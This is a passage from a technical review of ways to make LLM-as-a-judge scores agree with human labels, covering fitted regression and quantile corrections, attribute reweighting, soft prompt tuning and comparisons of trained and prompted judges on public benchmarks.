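Defenders of the third position think that a judge's scores often reflect the same strengths and faults that people notice, but on a different scale or with different weights. If so, a regression with a few parameters can learn from labelled examples how to convert the judge's scores into human ones, without anyone rewriting the prompt or retraining the judge. This position builds on results like those of the experiment on predicting how people's preferences split, where rescaling Gemma's probabilities with one fitted number removed about 80% as much error as reinforcement learning did.

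A judge can leave some scores on its scale almost unused. In *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025), a small open model rated 6,312 summaries from 1 to 7. The rubric described only scores 1, 4 and 7, with an instruction to interpolate the rest. The judge gave 99% of the summaries one of those three scores and never gave a 5 or a 6, while people gave 38% of the summaries a 5 or a 6. A fuller rubric might also have helped, but a small model fitted to the judge's scores can correct them without one.

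### From the judge's scores to a human label

A fitted layer has the general form

ŷ = f(x; θ)

Here x is the judge's output for a response, such as its scores on six criteria, ŷ is the predicted human label, and θ is a set of parameters. The evaluator chooses θ to make the predictions as close as possible to the human labels in the labelled set. The judge then scores new responses as before, and the function converts its scores into predicted human labels.

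With a single score j and a human score h, the simplest choice is a straight line, α + βj. The method of least squares gives

β = Σ(jᵢ − j̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / Σ(jᵢ − j̄)² and α = h̄ − βj̄

where j̄ and h̄ are the averages. Suppose a person and a judge score five answers from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Human score | Judge's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
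| D | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

The judge's scores average 4 and the person's average 3, and the judge never gives a 1 or a 2. The formulas give β = 6/4 = 1.5 and α = 3 − 1.5 × 4 = −3. Subtracting a point from every score would correct the average but leave all the scores between 2 and 4. The slope of 1.5 also spreads them over more of the scale. The fitted correction reduces the average error from 1.0 to 0.4. If the pass mark is 3, the uncorrected judge passes all five answers, while the corrected scores pass only C, D and E, as the person did. Real labels are noisier, so fitting to them takes many more than five labels.

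### Why one score keeps its order and several can change it

The line did not change the order of the answers. A and B still tie, as do D and E, and C is still between the two pairs. Any monotone correction has the same limit, because it can merge two scores into a tie but never reverse their order. It therefore cannot help when the judge scores the wrong answer higher.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 corrections on five datasets, with judges that included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Quantile matching, which replaces a judge's score with the human score at the same percentile, performed best overall. In the example above, the judge's 3s make up the lowest 40% of its scores, so a 3 becomes a 2, the highest score in the person's lowest 40%. Quantile matching cut the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, and raised the share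 of exact matches from about 42% to 55%. Across all the methods, the median Spearman correlation with people was 0.494 both before and after correction. Even the methods that were not monotone, and so could have changed the order of the scores, did not improve it.

A fitted layer can do more when the judge gives several scores, because it can learn from human labels how much weight to give each one. New weights can reverse the order of two responses even when the judge's answers stay the same, as in the example of the two replies about returned electronics.

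The fitted weights can also help diagnose why a judge's ratings differ from people's. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* proposes testing which features of a response explain the difference, with a correction for the number of features tested.

### Converting one label into another

At Amazon, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, corrected a judge's labels one task at a time. They wrote each label as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the chosen category, then fitted a matrix that converts the judge's rows into people's:

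W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀY

Z contains the judge's labels, Y contains the human labels, and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. Here λ was set to one millionth, so the result is in effect a lookup table that replaces each of the judge's labels with the one people most often gave to the same items.

The team tested this on 29 tasks with Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. They used 100 labelled items per task, or a quarter of the items if a task had fewer than 400. Agreement with people rose by an average of 142%.

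That average overstates the typical gain. For Claude 3 Sonnet it was 117%, but agreement on two of the tasks rose from about 5% to 80%. Without those two, the average falls to about 14%. The median gain was 5 percentage points, and agreement fell slightly on four tasks.

The method worked best on one of the two tasks, which was labelling queries to a medical chatbot. A nurse had labelled many of the queries "not medical", while the judges tended to call them "non-serious". The lookup table learned to replace "non-serious" with "not medical", and Claude's agreement with the nurse rose from 6% to 80%. But the table makes this replacement every time, so it also mislabels queries that are medical but not serious.

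The other task was rating the fluency of SummEval summaries. After the correction, all three judges were about 80% accurate, within a point of one another. They were similarly close, at 85%, when rating the risk of medical queries. This suggests that the correction was giving nearly every item the most common human label. Doing so can produce high accuracy, but kappa would be close to zero, and van den Burg and colleagues report only accuracy.

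### Combining answers to several questions

The earlier source of the idea is *LLM-Rubric*, a Microsoft method first presented in 2024. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 answer nine questions about conversations with an IT help assistant. Eight covered qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and the ninth was how satisfied the user would be, on a scale from 1 to 4. For each question, they recorded the probability of every possible answer. A small neural network then used these probabilities to predict how a particular annotator would rate satisfaction. Some of the network's weights were shared by all 24 annotators, and the rest were specific to each annotator.

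The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings of simulated conversations and tested it on 223 real ones. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, and the correlation with the annotators' ratings.

| Basis of the prediction | Error | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's satisfaction rating, uncorrected | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Judge's satisfaction rating, corrected | 0.78 | 0.21 |
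| Judge's answers to all nine questions, corrected | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| As above, plus the annotator's own answers to the other eight questions | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Always guessing the average rating gives an error of 0.82, and correcting the satisfaction rating alone barely improved on that. Adding the other eight questions roughly halved the error.

The size of that improvement is hard to interpret. On the simulated conversations, the method's error was also half that of a constant guess, yet the reported correlation was only 0.40. If both figures were calculated from the same pool of ratings, the correlation would have to be nearly 0.9. One explanation is that Hashemi and colleagues calculated correlations separately for each annotator, in which case much of the fall in error came from learning how generously each annotator rates. Removing the annotator-specific weights did raise the error on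 real conversations from 0.42 to 0.60.

A second Microsoft team simplified the method in *SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). They used one prompt to get whole-number scores for helpfulness, accuracy, coherence, fluency, safety, engagement and overall quality. A more detailed version of the prompt split these into narrower criteria. A standard statistical model, such as a random forest or a support vector machine, then predicted the human label from these scores. The table gives their main results with GPT-4.1 as judge. F1 combines precision and recall.

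| Test | Overall score, uncorrected | Overall score, corrected | Several scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, Spearman correlation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| SummEval, root-mean-square error | 1.46 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| MT-Bench, F1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The SummEval results match the theory closely. Correcting the overall score removed nearly two-thirds of the error without changing the ranking, while using several scores improved the ranking as well. A correlation of 0.74 is close to the 0.76 between a single expert and the average of the other experts. The result seems robust, since four of the five statistical models, including a simple linear regression, reached 0.74. The wording of the criteria still mattered, because none of the five models exceeded 0.67 with the broader rubric.

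On MT-Bench the gain is less reliable. With the detailed rubric, only two of six statistical models beat the uncorrected judge. A linear support vector machine reached the 0.86 in the table, but logistic regression, an equally simple method, reached only 0.66. With the broad rubric, none of the six beat the uncorrected judge.

Kola and colleagues say that 100 to 500 labels are typically enough. That fits the results on SummEval, where training on a fifth of the labels gave a Pearson correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the full set. But on MT-Bench, with a fifth of the labels (roughly 400 comparisons), the model did slightly worse than chance at ranking preferred cases above the others.

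Both tests used the same prompt, but the fitted layer prioritized the criteria differently in each. It relied most on coherence and helpfulness for MT-Bench's conversations, and on accuracy and coherence for summaries.

### Using the judge's written reasons

A judge's explanation may mention a fault that its score does not reflect. Sahoo and colleagues therefore fitted their regression to the explanation as well as the score. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its content, and predicted the human score as

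f = θ · (φ(e), b) + c

where φ(e) is the embedding, b is the judge's score, θ is a list of weights and c is a constant. If θ is 1 for the score and 0 for everything else, and c is 0, the prediction is the judge's original score. With enough labels, the regression should therefore do at least as well as the judge on the error it minimises. A second version treats the scores as separate categories and predicts the most likely one.

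Sahoo and colleagues compared both versions with fine-tuning the same judge on the same human scores. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2, with 859 labelled summaries and 2,030 labelled responses from HelpSteer2.

| Version | Summaries: squared error | Exact matches | Pearson | HelpSteer2: squared error | Exact matches | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 6.35 | 17% | 0.32 | 2.23 | 36% | 0.20 |
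| Regression on scores | 2.63 | 20% | 0.32 | 1.43 | 29% | 0.30 |
| Regression on categories | 3.24 | 23% | 0.32 | 1.66 | 42% | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 3.62 | 28% | 0.37 | 2.13 | 44% | 0.34 |

Regression on scores had the lowest squared error, but the fine-tuned judge had more exact matches and higher correlations. Predicting scores near the average helps keep squared error low. Based on the study's counts of human scores, predicting the average every time would give squared errors of about 2.87 and 1.56 on the two datasets. The regression's error was only about 8% lower than that on each dataset, and the fine-tuned judge's error was higher. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the regression matched the fine-tuned version's correlation on summaries and beat it on HelpSteer2, 0.29 to 0.23.

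Two further tests used synthetic preferences, so they are weak evidence about agreement with people. On one, with 680 labels, Llama with a fitted layer beat fine-tuned Llama by 80% to 72%. On the other, with 8,390 labels, fine-tuned Llama won by 77% to 69%. Fine-tuning also had the lower squared error on summaries once it could use all 8,590 labels. Fine-tuning changes billions of parameters, so it can make better use of a large labelled set.

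Fitting the regression is much faster than fine-tuning. On one A100 GPU, it took 0.8 minutes for the summaries and 1.3 minutes for HelpSteer2, while fine-tuning took 14 and 27 minutes. In use, the regression adds about a quarter to the time the judge takes to write its assessment.

### What a fitted layer cannot correct

No line could separate answers A and B in the worked example, because the judge gave both a 3. More generally, if a judge's output is the same for two responses, the fitted layer must give them the same prediction. Written reasons help only if they mention the difference between the responses.

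In the last row of Hashemi and colleagues' table, adding the annotators' own answers to the eight detailed questions raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.72. This suggests that the layer could combine answers well enough, but the judge had supplied poor ones. On redundancy, conciseness and efficiency, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with the annotators' at 0.06 or less. Some of the gap probably reflects personal habits that no judge could detect, since Kola and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between pairs of annotators on this dataset.

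A fitted layer also needs human labels for each new standard. Subasic and colleagues tested their methods on BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own rubric, and none reduced the error to the level that most reached on the other datasets. The researchers attribute this to the mixture of tasks, which a single correction has to average over, and recommend a separate fit for each task or quality.

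With few labels, a simple correction is safer. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction with a flexible one that can reshape the whole distribution of scores. With 100 labels, the two had the same average error, but the linear one matched the human distribution better. With 1,500, the flexible one did better on every measure. Even a linear correction can fail completely when labels are very scarce, as some did in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) when fitted to five human-rated items. That study also found that its judges improved when the prompt included examples rated by people, and that rescaling their scores could not replace those examples.

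Finally, the correction is specific to one judge and one prompt. Suppose a new model replaces the judge in the worked example and agrees with the person exactly. The old line would turn its correct 3 into 1.5 and its correct 2 into 0, which is not on the scale. The evaluator can reuse the human labels if the standard has not changed, but has to have the new judge score those items before refitting the line.

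### Whether it counts as training-free

Researchers disagree about whether to call this approach training. Subasic and colleagues call quantile matching "training-free" because it calculates the correction directly and leaves the judge's weights unchanged. Van den Burg and colleagues claim only that their method doesn't require retraining or fine-tuning the language model. Hashemi, Kola and their colleagues all say they train the added component. Sahoo and colleagues name the need for human training data as their method's main limitation.

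All of these methods learn from human labels, and Sahoo and colleagues' regression fits more than 4,000 weights to them. If a report says that a "training-free" method has matched a fine-tuned judge, a reader could wrongly conclude that better instructions were enough, or that the method needed no human labels.

These methods leave the judge unchanged, so most of them work with commercial models whose weights are closed. Hashemi and colleagues' version also needs the probability of every answer, which many commercial services do not provide. Kola and colleagues tested whether the full set of probabilities is necessary. The Spearman correlation with annotators was 0.37 when the fitted layer received all the probabilities, 0.36 when it received only the judge's two most likely answers to each question, and 0.28 when it received only the top one.

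## Which approach agrees better with people when given the same labels

A fair test of prompting, training and fitted layers would start from the same judge model, give every method the same labels, and compare the results on the same new items. Few published comparisons do this. Most compare a small trained judge with a much larger prompted one, so any difference in the results could come from the method or the model. For example, AutoCalibrate compared a prompted GPT-4 with far smaller trained evaluators, and OpenRubrics compared its trained 8-billion-parameter judge with Google's commercial models.

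The prompted judges in such comparisons often have no rubric either. *RightDiff* (2026) compares a new trained judge with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024, and notes that these judges follow no structured evaluation protocol, which a good rubric might have supplied. The number of labels is also unequal. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, the subject of *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, learned from 26 million preference pairs, while the rubric methods described so far used at most a few thousand.

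Testing only on data that resemble the training set also favours training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) first trained a large model to predict which of two short stories had received more votes on Reddit, and it was right on 79% of held-out pairs. They then had this model label more pairs and trained smaller judges on them. Reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the large model's labels from 60.0% to 83.2%.

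The gain is large, but the training and test pairs came from one collection of stories. The same model also labelled both sets, so the 83.2% measures agreement with that model. If the small judge's errors were unrelated to the labelling model's, the judge would agree with the Reddit votes on only about 69% of pairs. No judge in the test had a rubric describing what the voters liked, so the experiment cannot show whether a rubric would have produced some of the same gain.

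*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, mainly at Meta, September 2026) came much closer to a fair test because it compared a rubric, fine-tuning and a fitted layer on the same four judges and the same test pairs.

### Noticing a quality and giving it weight

Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources, including Chatbot Arena votes, ratings of summaries and RewardBench. They used 21 judges, from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion. Each judge chose the better response in every pair and also compared the two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy, empathy and verbosity.

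For each attribute, the judge only had to pick the response with more of it, whether or not that response was better. The researchers asked every question twice, swapping the order of the responses, and kept an answer only if the judge picked the same response both times. This took 182.7 million calls to the models.

The study was designed to separate perception, in which a judge identifies how responses differ, from prioritisation, in which it weighs those differences. In one example, two responses answered a question about the best home workout. One listed exercises, while the other said the answer depends on the person and recommended seeing a doctor or trainer. All 19 judges in the main analysis found the list more specific, and the 18 that gave a stable answer on which was more insightful chose the other response. Yet 11 judges preferred the list overall and 8 preferred the other response.

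Across all the data, two judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. Cao and colleagues call this "hidden consensus" and conclude that judges differ mainly in their priorities.

The conclusion is only partly convincing. The 85.9% covers only comparisons on which both judges gave a stable answer, about 22% of the comparisons on pairs where they chose different winners. When the researchers also counted "no stable difference" as an answer, the judges agreed slightly less about attributes (average kappa 0.425) than about overall winners (0.491). They rarely contradicted each other about differences they both detected, but often disagreed about whether there was a difference. Agreement was also weakest on some of the attributes that mattered most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on 91.5%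 of harmfulness comparisons but only 64.2% of comparisons of factual accuracy.

A small study with seven people had similar results. The raters agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but 57.6% of overall choices, across 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. In one case about choosing a stand mixer, they agreed on all three attributes they were shown but split evenly on the overall choice. Cao and colleagues picked cases in which the differences were easy to see, so agreement on ordinary pairs is probably lower.

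### Fitting the weights to labels

Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's observations and changed only their weights, which they call reweighting. It is a fitted layer, like the one in SAJA, but it uses comparisons instead of scores:

P(A preferred) = σ(b + Σ wₖdₖ)

Here dₖ is 1 if the judge found more of attribute k in response A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no stable answer. The weight wₖ sets how much the attribute counts, b is a constant, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model.

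Suppose A is more specific, B is more concise, the responses are otherwise alike, and b is zero. With weights of 0.8 for specificity and 0.3 for conciseness, the sum is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and A wins with probability 0.62. For readers who care more about brevity, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.9. The sum is then −0.6, and A's probability of winning falls to 0.35, even though the judge's observations are the same.

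The researchers fitted the formula to each judge's choices, so that the weights describe the judge's priorities. The weights varied considerably, with an average correlation of 0.61 between judges. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The researchers also fitted the formula to dataset labels, so that the weights describe the standard behind those labels. They fitted a new set of weights for each source because the standards conflict, since verbosity was associated with preferred responses in one source and with rejected ones in another.

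They used three quarters of each source for fitting and the rest for testing. Reweighting raised the judges' average agreement with the labels from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. One source, RM-Bench, inflates this average. The pairs taken from it always set a plain correct response against a more elaborate incorrect one, so a rule that favours the plainer response is nearly always right. Reweighting raised agreement by 29 points on RM-Bench and by an average of 4.0 points on the other 16 sources.

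### Four judges adapted in different ways

Cao and colleagues also tried rubric prompting and fine-tuning on four of the judges. The rubric for each source listed the six attributes with the largest fitted weights. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights and takes much less computation than changing all the weights. The table gives the percentage of 11,765 test pairs on which the judge's choice matched the label.

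| Method | Labels used | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted judge | 0 | 63.79 | 66.74 | 70.79 | 66.91 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per source | 4,352 | 65.70 | 66.43 | 70.96 | 64.81 |
| Reweighting, 87 attributes, 256 labels per source | 4,352 | 67.78 | 70.80 | 72.46 | 70.16 |
| Rubric prompting, six criteria | 35,156 | 66.83 | 68.14 | 73.33 | 68.07 |
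| Reweighting, the same six attributes | 35,156 | 68.58 | 70.94 | 73.26 | 70.69 |
| Reweighting, 87 attributes | 35,156 | 69.49 | 71.58 | 74.29 | 72.04 |
| Fine-tuning | 35,156 | 72.94 | 73.50 | 75.65 | 68.48 |

Fine-tuning on 256 labels per source barely helped overall. It improved the smallest judge by about two points, hardly changed the two larger Qwen models, and made Llama 4 Scout two points worse. Rubric prompting beat fine-tuning on all four judges, by 1.1 to 3.3 points.

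With all the labels, the order reversed, and fine-tuning beat rubric prompting by 6.1 points on Qwen3.5-4B, 5.4 on Qwen3.5-9B and 2.3 on Qwen3.5-27B. On Llama 4 Scout it led by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance in a test of this size. The fully fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter judge scored about the same as an unadapted Kimi K3, which has roughly 700 times as many parameters and was the best of the 21 unadapted judges at 72.70%.

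Reweighting was the most dependable method. With 256 labels per source, it beat fine-tuning on the same labels by 1.5 to 5.4 points, and on three of the four judges it needed only 32 labels per source to do so. With all the labels, it came first on Llama 4 Scout, but on the Qwen models it came second to fine-tuning.

Cao and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the change of order, though the experiment did not test it. A label records which response won but not why, and a few hundred labels are compatible with many explanations. Reweighting fits only 87 weights and a constant, while fine-tuning can change the judge in far more ways. With more labels, this flexibility helps, because a fine-tuned judge can learn to detect new qualities or to weigh qualities differently from one question to the next.

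### How equal the comparison was

An unequal comparison weakens the result that favours rubrics over training on few labels. The researchers chose the rubric's six criteria using weights fitted to the full training set, a median of 2,131 labels per source, while the fine-tuned judge it beat had only 256. Fine-tuning on the full set, which is the fairer comparison, scored higher than the rubric on all four judge models. Nobody has tested a rubric based on the smaller set. It might do nearly as well, since in a separate test on three sources the gains from reweighting levelled off after 128 to 256 labels.

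The rubric was also simple. It gave the judge a short list of qualities without weights, and its wording was not chosen by searching over alternatives, as the criteria in AutoCalibrate and SPEAR were. The researchers ranked attributes by the size of their weights and ignored the sign, so a list could include a quality that people disliked. A rubric that did not mark that quality as disliked might mislead the judge. The experiment therefore underestimates what instructions can do with 35,156 labels.

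The rubric's effect on the judges was also hard to predict. For Qwen3.5-4B, it raised accuracy but moved the judge's fitted priorities slightly further from those in the labels. For all four judges, the attribute comparisons made without the rubric predicted overall choices less well once the rubric was added. The rubric may have changed how the judges compared responses on each attribute as well as how much weight they gave it, but the researchers did not repeat the attribute questions with the rubric in place.

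The researchers fitted both fine-tuning and reweighting separately to each source, which put the two methods on equal terms in that respect but left each fine-tuned judge in the smaller condition with just 256 examples. One judge trained on all 4,352 might have done better or worse. The researchers did each fine-tuning run only once and with one recipe, so Llama 4 Scout's poor results may reflect unsuitable settings rather than a limit of training. At test time, reweighting used 174 of the judge's answers about each pair, while the fine-tuned judge gave one verdict.

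The scoring rule probably exaggerates the benefit of every form of adaptation. The labels contain no ties, and a judge got no credit for a tie or an unreadable verdict. On pairs of summaries, the unadapted Qwen3.5-4B scored 33.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so many of its verdicts were probably ties or unreadable. Reweighting, which always picks a winner, raised the score to 61.1%. The summary pairs account for about 2.3 of the 5.7 points the judge gained overall.

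### The results on human labels

Nine of the 17 sources in *JudgeProfile* record people's choices, and they supply 7,712 of the 11,765 test pairs. Two others carry labels from AI models, and the remaining six are benchmarks, some of which test whether responses are correct or follow instructions. Cao and colleagues break the results down by source only for reweighting. The table shows the 21 judges' average agreement with each set of human labels.

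| Source of human labels | Before reweighting (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 62.1 | 78.5 |
| SHP (Reddit votes on replies) | 58.1 | 66.9 |
| Summaries | 60.3 | 66.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 60.4 | 63.8 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harm) | 60.2 | 63.5 |
| PPE | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| WebGPT (answers based on web searches) | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Expert | 59.6 | 60.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 71.1 | 71.2 |

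Average agreement across the nine sources rose from 62.3% to 67.0%. MT-Bench accounts for more than a third of that gain, and the average gain on the other eight sources was 3.2 points. The starting agreement on MT-Bench is suspiciously low. The large Qwen3.5-122B began at 50.6%, whereas Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85% of such comparisons when they left out ties. The low start may again be partly due to counting ties as errors.

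Reweighting helped more where raters had a particular standard, as Reddit voters and readers of summaries probably did. It helped little on general conversations, where people's votes vary widely and the judge has already learned the usual standard. Written rubrics similarly helped least with general qualities such as fluency.

On JudgeBench, whose labels record correctness, reweighting made the best judges much worse. Kimi K3 fell from 93.5% to 80.5% and Qwen3.5-9B from 80.5% to 64.3%. The formula uses only the attribute comparisons, not the judge's own verdict. A judge that has solved a maths problem may have identified the right answer, which is more useful than 87 observations about style and reasoning.

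Full fine-tuning almost certainly also beat the rubric on human labels for the smaller Qwen judges, though the published figures do not show this directly. On Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning led the rubric by 5.4 points overall. If none of that lead came from the human-labelled pairs, fine-tuning must have led by about 16 points on the remaining third. The unadapted judge was already right on 78% of those, so a lead that large was barely possible. For Qwen3.5-27B, where the overall lead was only 2.3 points, the same calculation is inconclusive.

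### Learned prompts for a shop's chatbot

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, November 2026) reports a second experiment, which uses human ratings throughout. The data came from FairBotBench, whose shopping conversations have ratings from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, like those Kleinkop and colleagues used. Three people had rated each of the chatbot's turns, of which 9,615 were used for training and 1,941 for testing.

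Their method, soft prompt tuning, lies between writing instructions and changing the model. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A soft prompt is a series of extra vectors placed in front of these:

(p₁, …, p₃₂, e₁, …, eₙ)

The vectors e₁ to eₙ come from the written prompt, while p₁ to p₃₂ don't correspond to words, so people can't read them as they would a written rubric. Training adjusts only these 32 vectors and leaves the model's weights fixed. It uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning, and the target is the average human score rounded to a whole number. For Llama 3.1 8B, the soft prompt contains about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 8 billion in the model.

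The team trained a separate soft prompt for each of the three qualities on each of four small open models, two from the Qwen 3.5 family and two from Llama. Each model also had a short written rubric. For comparison, it tested the models with the short rubric alone and with the longer guideline the human annotators had used.

For toxicity, agreement with the human ratings was much better with the full guideline than with the short rubric. Krippendorff's alpha rose from −0.398, which is worse than chance, to 0.757 for Qwen 3.5 9B, and from −0.539 to 0.644 for Llama 3.1 8B. On bias and personalisation, the guideline helped some models and hurt others.

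The direction of the scale seems to have caused much of the trouble. In FairBotBench, 5 is always the best score, so a perfectly polite reply scores 5 for toxicity. The short rubric described every score correctly, but Llama often scored as if 5 meant very toxic. Reversing its scores raised alpha from −0.539 to 0.391. The guideline states near the start that 1 is worst and 5 is best, which may be why it worked so much better.

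Adding a trained soft prompt to the short rubric improved agreement in all 12 combinations of model and quality. It also did better than the full guideline, though only modestly on toxicity. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.752 over three training runs with a soft prompt, and scored 0.644 with the guideline and no training. Better instructions alone therefore achieved about nine tenths of the improvement. The team did not test the soft prompt with the guideline, which would have shown how much the labels add when the instructions are already good.

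For each combination, Janusko and colleagues tried two ways to start training and reported the one that scored better on the test set, which makes the results slightly too favourable. The effect is probably small, since there were only two options and the gains mostly held across three random seeds. Qwen 3.5 9B was especially stable, but the smallest Llama was not. On bias, one version of the smallest Llama's soft prompt did no better than untrained random vectors. Random vectors even improved some of the worst baselines, a sign of how badly the short rubric had failed.

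The study also tested two commercial judges, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra. Qwen 3.5 9B with a soft prompt agreed with people better than either of them on all three qualities. Llama 3.1 8B was clearly ahead on personalisation and had errors about as small as Terra's on the other two. Even the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen beat both commercial judges on personalisation. But the commercial judges received only the short rubric, without the guideline that had corrected the small models' poor toxicity ratings or any of the 9,615 labelled turns. So a small judge with thousands of local labels can beat a stronger one with poor instructions, though the study didn't test whether it would beat one with good instructions.

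The team tested the toxicity judges on 940 short texts from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about groups of people, to see whether they had learned more than the patterns of one dataset. With the short rubric alone, three of the four models again had a negative alpha. The soft prompts helped all four, and the best version of Qwen 3.5 9B reached 0.619. Some of the training carried over to a different kind of text, but part of the gain may have come simply from learning which end of the scale means toxic. Testing the full guideline on ToxiGen could have separated that from a better sense of what people find offensive.

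Janusko and colleagues also tested the soft prompt without the written rubric. Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people slightly better than before, while Llama 3.1 8B did worse on all three qualities. A soft prompt can therefore encode a whole scoring standard, at least for some models. They did not compare soft prompts with LoRA or other fine-tuning.

### Where trained and prompted judges stand on public benchmarks

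Public benchmarks show what an evaluator can expect from each kind of judge, but they compare finished judges rather than methods, and the labels used to build those judges differ greatly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026) uses new human-written prompts, because most other benchmarks reuse prompts from existing tests of language models. In most of the benchmark, a judge must pick the best of four responses, so guessing scores 25%.

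*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists results for 19 trained judges and two prompted ones. The table shows some of these results alongside results on the human preferences in PPE, where guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Kind | RewardBench 2 (%) | PPE human preferences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | trained | 78.2 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | trained | 76.7 | 64.2 |
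| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | trained | 76.7 | 52.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | trained | 64.4 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o | prompted | 64.9 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | prompted | 64.7 | 67.3 |

Of the 19 trained judges, 11 beat GPT-4o on RewardBench 2, but only Skywork-Reward-V2 beat it on human preferences. The QRM judge is among the best on RewardBench 2 but barely better than guessing on human preferences. A high rank on RewardBench 2 is therefore poor evidence that a judge agrees with people about ordinary conversations.

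Both prompted judges date from 2024, and newer ones score higher. In *JudgeProfile*, Kimi K3 chose the correct response in 94.4% of pairs from RewardBench 2 without a rubric. Choosing between two responses is easier than choosing among four. If its errors were independent, Kimi K3 would choose the correct response over all three incorrect ones about 84% of the time, which is higher than the best trained judge's score in the table. This estimate may be too high because Cao and colleagues kept only pairs on which another model gave a stable verdict.

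On the PPE human preferences, Kimi K3 scored 69.7%, about level with Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on 26 million pairs. Shen and colleagues' decomposition method raised GPT-4o from 67.1% to 73.7% on preferences from the same collection. The two studies used different samples, but GPT-4o's score without a rubric was almost the same in both, so the comparison is reasonable. Good criteria may therefore improve agreement with people more than using a newer model or training on millions of pairs.

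Trained judges still have an advantage on long answers. *Long-form RewardBench* (March 2026) reports that scalar reward models did better overall than judges that write out their verdicts, such as Claude Opus 4, although those judges did better on reasoning.

The most useful recent test of agreement with people comes from Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena. For *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 comparisons in which visitors tried two web applications, such as games or shop pages, and voted for the better one. They trained a scalar reward model, based on Qwen3.5-9B, with 20,160 votes all cast before the test votes, so the judge had to assess work by newer and more capable models.

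The trained judge agreed with the visitors on 70.2% of pairs according to the study's introduction, or 70.8% according to its results section. The prompted Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 69.1%. Chi and colleagues chose it partly for its low price, and it had no rubric drawn from the 20,160 votes. Both judges saw each application's code and a record of another model using the application. With only the code, Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 65.6% of pairs, so adding the record improved its agreement by 3.5 points, at least twice the trained judge's lead.

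## Which approach carries over to new tasks, formats and newer models

Most of the judges described so far were tested on data much like the data used to adapt them. In practice, conditions change in four ways. The task or criterion may be new, such as safety instead of helpfulness. The format may change from choosing between two responses to scoring one. The responses may come from newer and more capable models. A new model may also replace the judge.

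Training changes the weights of one model, so an evaluator who switches to a newer judge has to train again, although they can reuse the labels. Written instructions can be given to the new model unchanged, but they may not work as well.

### Four trained judges on each other's tests

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) is the classic test of trained judges. It ran PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, which had 7 or 13 billion parameters, on each other's test sets and compared them with a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The table's first three columns give the percentage of comparisons on which the judge matched the label, and the last gives the correlation with reference scores.

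| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus 13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| Prometheus 13B, scoring each response separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | – |
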